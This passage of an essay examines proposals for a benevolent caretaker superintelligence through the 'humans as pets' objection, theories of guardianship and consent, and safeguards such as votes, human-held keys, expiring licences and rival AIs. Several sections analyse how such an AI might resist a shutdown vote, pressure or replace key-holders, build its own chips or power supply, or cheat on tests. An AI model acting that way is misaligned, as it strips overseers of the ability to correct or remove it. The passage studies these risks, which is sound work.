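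Among the real proposals, the Night Watchman best protects against welfare without stakes because it doesn't provide welfare, so people would still have to feed and heal one another. But it would let Caroline die in her hospital bed, and it would not stop somebody else's AI from offering everyone what Prime Intellect offered. The Sysop gives almost no protection, since people could ask it for anything its rules allowed. CEV would preserve risk and effort if people on reflection wanted them, but then the caretaker would decide which dangers to leave in place.

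A veto like Balogh's, which the trained network cannot alter, would have helped Lawrence if he had installed it before Prime Intellect found the hospital. It might also have preserved his other mistakes. His definition of "human" excluded aliens, and Prime Intellect froze four hundred inhabited worlds because their people might one day threaten humanity. Lawrence had tried for centuries to talk it out of this.

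## The objection that humans would become pets or zoo animals

Critics of a caretaker superintelligence often object that it would give everybody a life much like that of a well-kept dog. Underhill lives this way at the end of "With Folded Hands", with a house, plenty of food, constant supervision and no work, and he says he is perfectly happy. The comparison is more than 160 years old, and several of the people who made it thought such a life would be rather pleasant.

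### From Butler to Musk

In June 1863, Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand. He described machines as a new kingdom of life, evolving much faster than plants or animals. He argued that by keeping the useful machines and dropping the others, people did for machines what natural selection does for living things. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to become for them what intellect is for humans. Humanity would then be to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

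Butler wrote that people would probably be better off under the machines' "beneficent rule" than in their present wild state, since people treat their own animals kindly on the whole. He also argued that the machines would have reason to be kind because they would need people to feed them, repair them and above all build them. But he admitted that machines might one day reproduce without help. A superintelligence with its own mines and chip factories could do that, so this argument wouldn't apply to it.

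Butler ended the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. If people found that impossible, he wrote, it would prove that they were already enslaved and content to be. It is hard to tell how far he was joking. Nine years later, a passage in his satirical novel *Erewhon* described people who accept becoming like horses and dogs because they expect to live comfortably. The passage calls this future "dishonourable". This is the modern form of the pet objection, which doesn't depend on anyone suffering.

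The best-known version comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about an early mobile robot, Darrach (1970) quotes him as saying of computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky meant this as a warning about computers that ran a country's economy or nuclear defences and had come to value their own efficiency above their ethical obligations. He thought that switching off such a system would be like cutting off the country's food supply, so people might never regain control.

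The attribution is good but not perfect. Darrach printed the words as a direct quotation, but Minsky later complained that the article had misquoted him on another point, a forecast of human-level AI within three to eight years. Minsky also liked to shock people. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, recalls a former associate's advice not to use any outrageous remark unless Minsky said it three times. American Heritage (2001) attributes a gloomier line to Minsky, that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", but its origin is much less clear.

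Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, meant his version of the pet comparison kindly. When Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot, Shannon said he easily could, and that he could picture a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". In a separate answer, about chess computers, he said he was rooting for machines. After Shannon died, Fehlinger (2001), in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*, forwarded a message to a mailing list that ran the two answers together as one quotation, which makes Shannon sound eager for people to lose. According to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, he doubted that machines would take over.

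In 2015 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak told a conference in Austin that he had stopped worrying about machines replacing people. He reasoned that machines clever enough to do so would know they had to preserve nature, which includes people. He liked the idea of being the family pet, and had started feeding his own dog steak because he wanted to treat it as he would want to be treated. Elon Musk, who was less optimistic, told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson the same year that people might become something like pet Labradors if they were lucky. In 2016 he proposed linking brains to computers so that people would not become like house cats.

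Van Belle proposes a serious version of Wozniak's joke, a principle he calls *recurprocity*. A superintelligence might treat lesser beings well because it hopes for similar treatment from whatever surpasses it. He has high confidence in this principle, though he says no empirical evidence supports any of the principles on his list. But kindness to humans would protect the superintelligence only if its successor knew about that kindness and chose to reward it. Hope for mercy may also not be enough to motivate kindness, since Christians have hoped for God's mercy for two thousand years and have generally kept eating animals.

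### Four complaints in one comparison

Somebody who says that people would become pets may be making any of four claims.

- The keeper values us for its own purposes. A dog owner wants company, a farmer wants wool, and a zoo wants visitors or a surviving stock of pandas.
- The keeper shapes us. People turned wolves into dogs by deciding which animals could breed, and some of the results, such as pugs that struggle to breathe, suit the owners much better than the dogs.
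- We live inside limits we did not set. The dog doesn't know why it may not go into the road, and had no part in making the rule.
- We have no future of our own making. A dog's life may be long and pleasant, but dogs as a species are not working toward anything, and people will decide what dogs are like in 500 years.

The four can occur separately, although the comparison with pets makes them seem inseparable because all four are true of most dogs. A good zoo, for example, confines its wolves more tightly than most owners confine their dogs, but it avoids the shaping that produced dogs because it tries to keep its wolves as close to wild as it can.

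Selective breeding can change behavior quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, using only the tamest of each generation as parents. Lyudmila Trut, who continued the experiment after him, reported that by the tenth generation 18% of the pups whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. Ten human generations take about 250 years, not much longer than the term Goertzel proposed for his Nanny. Belyaev let only a small minority of his foxes breed, which no benevolent caretaker would do to people, but a caretaker that edited genes or raised children could shape people by those means.

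The tame foxes were probably happier in their cages than their ancestors had been, so shaping may also remove any distress about the other three.

### Tegmark's three keepers

In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures with advanced AI, ranging from utopias to extinction. In three of them, a superintelligence has power over people and keeps them alive.

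*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) describes a *benevolent dictator*, an AI that runs society and enforces strict rules. Everybody knows this, and most people think it is a good thing. In Tegmark's book, this AI divides the Earth into sectors for different ways of life, such as art, religion, learning or pleasure, and people may move between them. The *protector god* also works for human happiness, but it intervenes only in ways that let people feel in control of their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. The *zookeeper* keeps some humans for its own reasons, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Tegmark observes that zoos are designed for the happiness of people rather than pandas, so a human zoo would probably be less pleasant than it could be.

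Judging each scenario by the four claims gives different results.

| | Benevolent dictator | Protector god | Zookeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values us for its own purposes | No | No | Yes |
| Shapes us | Somewhat, through the rules people grow up with | It controls what people believe about their own situation | Not necessarily |
| Sets limits we did not choose | Yes, openly | Yes, in secret | Yes, openly |
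| Leaves us no future of our own making | Largely | Partly, though people think they are making it | Yes |

The entries are inferences, and a reader could dispute some of them. Only the zookeeper clearly supports the complaint that the caretaker keeps humans for its own purposes. The protector god would look least like a pet owner to the people living under it, but they would also know the least about their position.

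If the dictator had a sector where people may risk their lives, the climber would move there and climb. The zookeeper would let her climb only if it wanted to see humans climbing. The protector god would let her go, but it might secretly hold back a rockfall, and the mountain that supposedly kills 1 in 50 would then be much safer than she believes. The dictator's subjects could at least hold a vote to switch the machine off. People who doubted that the protector god existed would hardly think of holding one, and the zookeeper would have no reason to count the votes.

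The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, asked visitors to its website to vote for their preferred scenario and displayed a running breakdown of the results. The votes are weak evidence of public opinion, because voters chose whether to take part and many had presumably just read about the book. They are also of little use for judging the protector god scenario, because the voters knew about the arrangement and the people living under it wouldn't.

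### Whether anything would want humans as pets

Minsky and Musk both treated becoming pets as the lucky outcome for humans, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think even this is too hopeful. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence that happened to enjoy something like pets would have no reason to keep humans as they are. People bred wolves into dogs, keeping the traits they liked and changing the rest. With better technology, they would probably design pets that were more affectionate, lived longer and never chewed the furniture. A machine able to rearrange matter could likewise make whatever best satisfied its taste, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if that were an ordinary human being.

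This is a strong argument against the hope that humans could survive by being likeable. It applies to Shannon's friendly robots and to Banks's Minds, which could make creatures whose love affairs they would find more interesting than those of humans.

However, the argument assumes that the machine values humans for a quality they have, such as being amusing, whereas some keepers value the original itself. Conservationists, for example, don't want to replace wild wolves with friendlier ones. Wozniak expected machines to think like conservationists, and Van Belle's "insurance principle" suggests why they might. A machine might preserve humans because it could not reproduce certain human experiences without a biological body and would not want to lose those experiences.

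A caretaker that preserved humans as a conservationist preserves a species would keep them as they are, but it wouldn't keep many of them. In standard population genetics, a population of N breeding individuals loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic diversity each generation. A thousand years is about 40 human generations, so retaining 90% of human genetic diversity for that long would take roughly 190 breeding people. The caretaker might also refuse to let humans change, since it would value them as they are now.

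Unlike a pet owner, a caretaker in the sense used by Yudkowsky, Goertzel or Hinton would want the particular people in its care to do well. Replacing them with more satisfying creatures would defeat that goal, much as a mother would not accept a better-behaved child in exchange for her own. So Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't show that a correctly aligned caretaker would replace anyone. It does show how little room there is for error, because a machine that valued happy faces or good company could find creatures that provided them better than humans do.

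### Living for one's own sake, and talking back

Defenders of a caretaker can reply that a keeper need not act for its own purposes. A trustee who manages an orphan's inheritance has great power over it but may not spend any of it on herself. Some sanctuaries for retired circus elephants sell no rides, breed no calves, and exist only because the elephants need somewhere to live. If its makers succeed, the caretaker will likewise use its power for humans' benefit rather than its own, so calling humans its pets would misdescribe its motive.

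The sanctuary still has a fence, though, and its staff decide what is good for an elephant. Loving dog owners likewise have their dogs neutered, choose their food and decide when a sick dog is in too much pain to be kept alive, and most sincerely mean to benefit the dog. An arrangement can exist for the benefit of those in its care and still give them no say in it.

The most obvious difference from dogs is that humans can speak, argue and understand their situation. Someone in a sanctuary for humans could ask why the fence is there, point out that it is in the wrong place, or agree to it if the reason was good. Van Belle's summary of research on animal ethics suggests that people give even sentient animals far weaker protection than they give one another. But animals have never been able to object in words, so nobody knows how people would treat a species that could.

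A common response is that the gap in intelligence would make human speech sound like barking to a superintelligence. This seems wrong, because a superintelligence would understand human languages better than humans do, and being outclassed in argument doesn't turn someone into an animal. A person of modest abilities who lives next door to a Nobel laureate is not her pet, mainly because he can give reasons, follow hers and make up his own mind.

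The harder problem is whether the caretaker would act on what people tell it. Underhill spoke clearly to the humanoids, but it did him no good. Prime Intellect understood every word Caroline said, but it considered only the parts about harm. Being able to speak helps people only if the caretaker lets them make some decisions, including ones it disagrees with. Otherwise, their understanding may make things worse, because Tegmark's captive humans, unlike a panda, know they live in a zoo.

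The complaint about limits also needs narrowing. Everyone is born under laws made by people who are now dead, and nobody thinks this makes citizens pets. Citizens can at least try to change those laws, and whether people could do the same with a caretaker's rules is a question about domination. These replies do least to answer the complaint about the future. A caretaker could care about people for their own sake, leave their nature alone, listen to them and consult them about the limits it sets, and people might still have nothing left to do that depended on them.

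### The Shepherd Test

Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, propose testing how an AI treats weaker agents placed under its control. They call this the Shepherd Test because a shepherd looks after a flock and protects it from predators, but sometimes kills an animal. An AI would have to show that it cares for a weaker agent, controls it, is willing to use it for the AI's own long-term ends, and can justify all this morally.

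Their main example is a household robot that shares a house with a cleaning robot that gets lost, a toy robot that often breaks down and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot is rewarded only for how well the house runs and has no rules for how to treat the others. Freeing the cleaning robot when it is stuck counts as care, shutting the pet out of rooms for no reason counts as control, and using the toy robot to block sunlight counts as instrumental use. Testers would then ask the household robot to explain its behavior.

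Bouneffouf and colleagues report no experiment, and nobody seems to have published a run of their test since, perhaps partly because the pass mark is vague. They score an agent from 0 to 1 on instrumental use, control, care that brings it no direct benefit, and the priority it gives to its own survival. To pass, it must reach a threshold on each. The thresholds for use, control and survival must be well above 0.5, but the threshold for care only has to lie within an unspecified range. They call moral justification crucial but don't score it.

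Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for use, control and survival, and 0.4 for care. A sheep farmer might score 0.9 on the first three and 0.5 on care, and would pass. The keeper of an elephant sanctuary might score 0.1 on use and 0.9 on care, and would fail because the use score is too low. Hinton's AI mother would presumably fail for the same reason. Yet the authors say that an AI that passes would recognise the danger of domesticating humans and avoid it. They suggest a "Shepherd-compliant" certificate for AI systems, but their formula would give it only to systems that score high on using and controlling humans.

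Reporting the scores separately, without a pass mark, would make more sense, since a caretaker ought to score low on use and high on care. Researchers could try this now by putting a capable language model in charge of weaker ones for a long task and recording whether it helps them when doing so is to its own disadvantage, whether it rewrites their instructions to make them easier to manage, and whether it accepts a refusal. The results would be hard to extend to people, because a robot that lets a toy break down may have correctly concluded that toys don't mind. Hinton's "Volkswagen effect" would also be a problem here.

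## Whether a benevolent ruler needs consent

Whether people need any say over a caretaker's rules is a version of an old question. Plato proposed that those who know best should rule, an idea political theorists call *guardianship*. The political scientist Robert Dahl criticised it in a chapter of *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). A superintelligence would be a much better qualified guardian than Plato's philosophers. Some objections to guardianship rest on human failings that a machine might lack, so they may no longer hold. Others concern the relation between ruler and ruled, and would apply to any ruler.

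### Dahl's case against guardians

Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, finds three arguments in Dahl. The first is that ordinary people are no less competent in moral matters than any elite. The second is that an elite the people do not control will not act on moral truth even if it knows it. The third is that only the people themselves can say who belongs to the elite.

The argument about competence compares humans with humans, and it works well against rule by colonels or aristocrats. A superintelligence would know far more than any voter about what a new tax would do to poor families. That knowledge doesn't obviously settle how much those families' losses should count against other people's gains, but it's hard to be confident that voters would judge this better. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, accepts that a superintelligence might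 have the knowledge Dahl thought no human guardian could have, and says the deeper case against guardianship would then have to succeed without the argument about competence.

The argument for controlling rulers rests partly on human selfishness, which Yudkowsky and Goertzel thought a designed mind need not share. But control also corrects honest mistakes. A selfless machine with a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people would need correcting as much as a corrupt minister does.

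The argument about who picks the guardians is weakened least when the ruler is a machine, and may even be stronger. People would have to decide which AI was wise and good. Hinton feared that a machine could cheat on such a test, and it could probably do so better than any human candidate.

Shaveko rejects all three arguments and concludes that governing takes virtues and skills that some people have more of than others, which casts doubt on the case for universal suffrage. The arguments are instrumental, meaning they defend democracy as a way of getting good results, so someone who believes a caretaker would get better results needs a different kind of reason to refuse one.

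### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can be unfree even under a master who never interferes with them. He revives a Roman idea of freedom and told Persuasion that being free means having no boss. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains that a free person can make a standard range of choices under the law's protection, whatever others wish. A slave lacks this protection, however much latitude the master gives. Prospect's *Just Freedom* describes his modern example, Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Pettit thinks Nora is unfree even though her husband Torvald, who has enormous power over her, denies her nothing and doesn't interfere with her choices.

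Torvald's behaviour is faultless by stipulation, so the objection is to his relationship with Nora, and making the ruler kinder or wiser doesn't answer it. John Stuart Mill's complaint that the abilities of a good despot's subjects decline is a separate one, since Nora might be as capable as anybody. According to Rost, Pettit holds that a state can coerce people without dominating them if they have an "equally shared control" over it. A caretaker that nobody could remove or redirect would fail this test even if it never interfered with anyone.

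A defender could reply that Nora is at risk because Torvald might change his mind, whereas a machine with fixed goals wouldn't. Such a machine would make Nora safer from mistreatment, but it wouldn't give her any more say. Fixed goals that nobody can alter resemble a constitution that can't be amended and that interprets and enforces itself.

Another objection is that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. Any large enough group of citizens could band together against any one of them, so if the mere power to interfere makes people unfree, everyone is already unfree. Niko Kolodny has also challenged the weight that republicans like Pettit put on non-domination in deciding what the state should do. The crowd example does suggest that domination comes in degrees, since a crowd has to recruit members, agree on a plan and stay committed to it, while a caretaker only has to decide. Someone who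 thinks perfect non-domination is impossible could still think that a caretaker would make matters much worse.

### What makes the expert the boss

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) argues that knowing best does not by itself give someone authority, by which he means the moral power to put people under obligations by commanding them. He calls inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge the *expert/boss fallacy*: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, knows more than her patients, but her right to operate comes mainly from their consent.

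Estlund breaks the case for rule by experts into three claims, that there are true standards for judging political decisions, that some people know those standards better than others, and that their knowledge entitles them to rule. Many democrats deny that such standards or such experts exist. Estlund accepts that both exist but denies that expertise entitles anyone to rule. In his view, nobody has authority over others without a justification that every *qualified* point of view could accept. Crazy and vicious points of view don't qualify, but many mistaken ones do. Even if the pope has direct access to God's will, atheists can reasonably doubt it, so Catholic doctrine cannot justify coercing them. Any proposed class of experts would face similar reasonable doubts.

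The economist Bryan Caplan, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), answered that "because I know best" seems a much better reason than "because there are more of us". Estlund had already agreed, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), that majorities boss people too and that some bosses are legitimate. He compares majority rule to a jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because trials tend to get the answer right and reasonable people can accept the procedure. He doesn't rely on fairness alone, since flipping a coin is equally fair. A voter who loses under majority rule loses only that decision, but under rule by experts some people are formally and permanently subject to others, which Estlund thinks needs an extra justification.

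Much of his objection would fail by its own standard if a caretaker's record became so good that only crazy or vicious people doubted its wisdom. That could happen on technical questions, just as no reasonable person now insists on forecasting the weather by hand. Doubts about whether the machine's aims are good are less likely to disappear, because a machine better at governing would also be better at appearing good. Pettit's objection would stand even if nobody doubted the machine.

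Jason Brennan, who favours giving informed people more political power, replies that his argument needs only the premise that uninformed and irrational people should not have power over others, not that experts deserve power. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* praises this reply. Every voter looks uninformed compared with a superintelligence, but the argument depends on whether voters are competent enough, and they might be even if something else were vastly better. Showing that voters should not have power also wouldn't show that a superintelligence should.

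### Authority as a service

The strongest case on the other side comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. His *service conception* resembles Alexander's claim that the state is a service provider, but Raz specifies when the service gives the provider a right to command. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out three conditions.

1. People act better on the reasons they already have if they follow the authority than if they don't. Raz calls this the *normal justification thesis*.
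2. The matter is one on which it's better to act well than to decide for oneself.
3. The authority bases its commands on the reasons that already apply to the people it commands. A caretaker prescribing a medicine must be trying to cure the patient, rather than to test the drug.

On this account, a command replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons rather than adding one more reason to weigh. Suppose a woman choosing her medicines gets the right one 70 times in 100, and the caretaker gets it right 99 times. If she follows the caretaker only when she already agrees, she takes what she would have taken anyway and is still right 70 times. She benefits from the caretaker's greater accuracy only if she lets its judgement replace hers.

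Consent has very little to do with whether a ruler is legitimate. It can make the difference for a regime that otherwise falls just short, but it cannot make a bad authority legitimate. A good authority doesn't need consent, so a caretaker that was good enough at helping people do what they have reason to do could have a right to rule people who had never agreed to it.

Raz's second condition limits the caretaker's authority. He thinks that people partly create what is valuable in their own lives by choosing projects and relationships, so on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. The climber's choice to climb seems to be one of these, so even a caretaker that knew she would be happier playing the cello would have no authority to stop her. But the condition includes no threshold of risk at which that would change. Some people who would defend her choice if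 the mountain killed 1 in 50 climbers would want to stop her if it killed half, and the caretaker would probably be the one to decide where the limit was.

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. For example, a man might end up much richer by doing whatever his thrifty sister told him about money. That is a good reason to listen to her, but it doesn't give her the standing to give him orders or to complain of disobedience when he ignores her advice. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, doubts that a ruler's greater wisdom completely soothes "the sting of command". Rondel, in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that good outcomes cannot fully explain why democratic decisions bind people, because the moral quality of the procedure matters too.

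Raz's view is most convincing in emergencies. People who ignore a fire officer's order to evacuate a burning building get in the way of others, and few would ask whether they had consented to the officer's authority. The view is less convincing for a ruler with permanent power over everything.

The vote to switch the caretaker off also poses a problem for Raz. If its forecast of disaster is correct, the voters would do better by their own reasons to obey it and let it stay. But Raz wrote in 2006 that "to exist authorities must be knowable", meaning that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. The voters cannot independently check the forecast, so by this standard the caretaker lacks authority over them even if it is right. Asimov's Machines would also fail this standard, because they hid what they were doing.

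Kirby argues that Raz is inconsistent about the knowability requirement, because he seems to drop it when he discusses what a government with true beliefs about the good life owes to citizens with false ones. Kirby thinks Raz must choose, because obeying an authority remains an exercise of one's own judgement only if the requirement holds, and such a government can rule the people who disagree only if it doesn't. A supporter of a caretaker who relies on Raz faces the same choice. Dropping the requirement would let the machine overrule a doubtful public, but obeying it would no longer be an exercise of people's own judgement. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* raises three separate concerns about the requirement.

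### Holding a far more capable ruler to account

Rost argues in an April 2026 paper that theories of government have always assumed *cognitive comparability*, meaning that rulers and the people they rule have roughly equal mental abilities. Nobody stated the assumption because it had always held. Raz's theory requires subjects to be able to assess a ruler's record, and Pettit's requires citizens to be able to recognise arbitrary interference.

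Rost evaluates an arrangement much milder than most caretaker proposals. A constitution limits the superintelligence to a defined task, such as monitoring threats to human survival. Human institutions must renew its mandate periodically and may suspend or dissolve it, and it at least tries to do its job. Rost still finds structural failures on four of six tests: legitimacy, non-domination, staying within its scope, and resilience if it fails. The other two, accountability and willingness to accept correction, depend on technical problems that researchers might solve.

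Elected politicians leave monetary policy to central bankers but hold them to account through published minutes, compulsory testimony and the power to replace the governor. If the minutes are vague, legislators can still question the governor, and their own economists can tell them whether inflation is on target. With a superintelligence, all these checks would weaken, because each relies on overseers who can judge the work for themselves. A legislature could see that a harvest was poor, for instance, but would have to take the caretaker's word that the harvest would have failed without its intervention. The caretaker could also predict and influence the figures people used to assess it.

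Better tools for reading a machine's reasoning might not be enough. Rost separates *opacity*, where people lack access to the reasoning, from *incomprehensibility*, where they have full access and still cannot follow it. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, is opaque only because its maker claims trade secrecy. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult its scores, with warnings, but not treat them as decisive. Judges can keep advice separate from decision because they can reach a view without the program.

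Part of Rost's result is true by definition, because Rost calls an asymmetry "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough for the usual checks to work. The open question is which tasks would lie beyond that point. People can often judge a result without understanding the method, as a patient does when she walks again after an operation. Rost suggests confining a superintelligence to areas where people can judge it by outcomes. But the main reason for wanting a caretaker is to prevent wars and plagues, and when none occurred, people couldn't tell whether the caretaker had prevented one or there had been no danger.

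Limits of that kind would also be hard to keep. Legislatures that saw the machine succeed would vote to give it more to do, it would exceed its mandate in emergencies and win approval afterwards, and problems within its mandate would turn out to depend on others outside it. People might never have consented to the resulting government, even though they had consented to many of the steps that led to it.

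### Five safeguards and a vote

Supporters of a caretaker can offer people a vote, a veto, a way to leave, a fixed term for the caretaker, or several rival AIs. The second test situation, in which people vote to switch the caretaker off, shows how effective each would be.

The vote cannot by itself force a caretaker to do anything. Defeated presidents leave office partly because soldiers and officials would stop obeying one who stayed, but a caretaker with its own robots would need neither soldiers nor officials. Rost illustrates the effect of an advisory vote with an example from the European Union. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed regulation on strikes and other collective action, and the European Commission withdrew it. But the rules allowed the Commission to keep the proposal, and it said it had withdrawn it for lack of support in the Council, where member governments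 vote. The objection succeeded because the Council had real power and was already unenthusiastic, and a caretaker would have no such body above it.

Vetoes vary a lot in strength. If people can only cancel the caretaker's decisions, they have to notice them first. Reviewers who read 100 of a million daily decisions would see 1 in 10,000, probably ones the caretaker had chosen to show them. A rule that certain actions cannot happen until people approve them is much stronger, especially if approval requires something physical, such as keys that humans hold to a weapons store or a power supply. In the test situation, the people with the keys to the power supply could carry out the vote, but the caretaker would then have a strong reason to persuade, frighten or replace them, or to build another power supply.

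Being able to leave helps individuals more than majorities. In the test, the majority want the machine turned off, which they can't achieve by moving away. Exit also requires somewhere to go, as in the Culture, and a caretaker probably wouldn't leave any place entirely alone, since someone there might build the weapons it wants to prevent. Emigration restrains human rulers because they lose taxpayers and soldiers, but a caretaker needs neither.

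The Roman republic's dictators served a fixed term of six months and could not change the constitution. Rost recalls Cincinnatus, who took the office in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. The people around him expected him to leave and could have punished him for staying. Caesar later had himself made dictator for life. Goertzel's Nanny would have to choose to leave, as Cincinnatus did. A better design would make the caretaker's power lapse unless people renewed it, for instance by using chips that stop working without a new licence. A majority that wanted it gone would then only have to withhold renewal. But a caretaker that could make its own chips could ignore the licence, and it would have a reason to if it expected a disaster.

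Rival AIs are the only safeguard here that could overpower a caretaker that defied the vote. Suppose there are five equally strong AIs, each with an independent 10% chance of defying the vote, and any three can enforce it. The chance that three or more defy it is then about 0.9%. If all five are copies, or were trained in the same way, the chance stays close to 10%. Their choices are also unlikely to be independent in the test situation, because if the forecast of disaster is sound, all five will probably reach it and refuse for the same reason. Rivals would protect people much better from one AI that had gone wrong than from several that agreed. They would also bring back some of the danger of war between powerful agents that Yudkowsky's Sysop was meant to end.

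Rost argues that a superintelligence will accept correction only if it wants to, its architecture makes resistance impossible, or it is too weak to resist. Nobody has demonstrated such an architecture for a system that capable, and a machine too weak to resist would not have a caretaker's decisive power. That leaves its willingness, which would put people in Nora's position, with a right that lasts only as long as the powerful party chooses to honor it. Rost allows that a capable machine might reason its way to accepting correction, because people's trust would help it govern. That motive would be weakest when the machine expected a catastrophe.

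A defender can fairly say that human constitutions also last only while armed people respect them. But each of those people can refuse to join a coup, whereas the caretaker may decide alone. Human-held keys, expiring licences and rival AIs with different training would restore some of that ability to refuse. They would also make the caretaker a weaker protector, because someone who wanted to start a war could try to influence the key-holders too.

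### Whether one generation can consent for the next

Even if humanity accepted a caretaker with no off switch in an honest referendum, people born later would not have voted on it. Estlund points out that most people in nearly every state have never consented to their government. John Locke tried to solve this problem by arguing that anyone who enjoys a state's benefits consents to it. By that reasoning, a child whom the caretaker cured of leukaemia would have agreed to be governed by it. Estlund replies that people would then consent without realising it, which defeats the purpose of asking.

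Estlund's own solution could better support the case for a caretaker. He suggests that refusing consent to an authority has no effect when the refusal is wrong. If someone who has helped you a great deal now badly needs help cleaning their garage, you would be wrong to refuse to work under their direction, so you are under their authority whether or not you agree. He calls this *normative consent* and uses it to explain why people must obey a democracy they never joined. A supporter of the caretaker could say that anyone born later would be wrong to reject a machine that prevents nuclear war, so their refusal wouldn't count either.

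Estlund's argument for democracy also requires an arrangement that every qualified point of view could accept, and a machine whose goodness is disputed does not meet that requirement. In the garage case, normative consent creates a duty to help without giving anyone permission to force you. A caretaker would need permission to use force to stop people from switching it off.

Constitutions are a closer comparison. No living American voted to ratify the US Constitution in 1788, but Americans have amended it 27 times and could replace it. The founders of a caretaker that nobody could remove would be giving away their descendants' power to make such changes. Mill thought people should not be able to sell even themselves into slavery, because doing so gives up the freedom that justifies letting them choose.

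The referendum could be repeated, perhaps every 25 years, so that people born after the first one could vote. The result would be weaker evidence of consent if the caretaker had raised the voters, and it would count as consent only if a majority against the caretaker would actually end its rule. If the caretaker abolished death and 100 million people were born each year, those born after the first referendum would need about 80 years to equal the 8 billion who were alive for it. Until then, the older group could outvote everyone born since.

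## Whether being looked after makes people less capable

A referendum on the caretaker every 25 years would be worth little if people gradually lost the ability to judge what they were voting on. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French political writer, expected a similar decline under a much weaker ruler. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined a mild, provident power that would secure everyone's pleasures and watch over their fate. He wrote that this power, unlike a parent preparing children for adulthood, would try to keep people in "perpetual childhood". It would seldom use force, but would cover society with small, complicated rules until people resembled a flock of timid, hard-working animals.

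Tocqueville assumed that these people would still hold elections, but he didn't think elections would save them. He thought people who no longer manage their own affairs lose the habit of deciding, and he could not see how they would choose their rulers well.

John Stuart Mill explained how the decline might happen. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he granted his opponents a despot of superhuman ability who governs well, and asked, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?" He thought they would become passive because, apart from a few scholars, people think hard about a question only when their conclusion might make a difference. Chess is consistent with his argument. People have gone on studying it long after computers began beating world champions, but tournaments ban the computers, so the players' own thinking still decides their games.

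Mill also considered a despot who allows a free press and public debate, which would keep people's minds active. Sooner or later the public would disagree with him. He would then have to either give way and become a constitutional king, or suppress a public that had formed its own opinions. A caretaker that kept its people capable would have the same difficulty, because capable people are the most likely to organise a vote to switch it off.

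### A cruise ship and a guardian

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell named the modern version of this worry *enfeeblement*. He estimated that people have spent roughly a trillion person-years learning and teaching to keep civilisation going, because knowledge died out unless new people learned it. Once machines can both store and use that knowledge, the practical reason for learning it disappears, and Russell thought the loss would be very hard to reverse. Rousse quotes his description of people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".

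Russell considered the reply that a well-designed machine would foresee people becoming less capable and refuse to do too much for them. He agreed that it might, but thought that short-sighted people would overrule it. It can seem pointless for any one person to spend ten years learning what a machine already knows, and if everybody reasons this way, humanity loses the ability to run its own affairs. This is a coordination problem, which caretakers are supposed to be good at solving. A caretaker could insist that people keep learning, which an adviser could only recommend.

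Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people would be enfeebled even if the machine were perfectly aligned. He compares its rule to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone it considers incapable. People would hand over decisions because the machine made better ones, institutions would come to resist human decisions, and people's unused skills would fade. One of his examples is a self-driving car that refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because it is raining. The refusal would have some justification, since Krook cites insurance data in which one company's driverless cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

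Krook's main case is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money, work and daily schedule from 2008 to 2021. Her case is a good example of what such control feels like, but a poor example of lost ability, because she toured the world during those years and argued for her own release in court. A person could also become incapable of running their own life while remaining formally free.

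The comparison does show, though, that guardianship may produce the incapacity on which the guardian's authority depends. If people had become less able to manage without the caretaker, its forecast of disaster in the second test situation would be more likely to be true, partly because of its own care.

### Doctors after the AI is switched off

Tocqueville, Mill and Russell relied on argument and observation. Researchers have since measured what happens to a skill when a machine shares the work, most directly in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer.

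Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. The date of the examination determined whether the system was on. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

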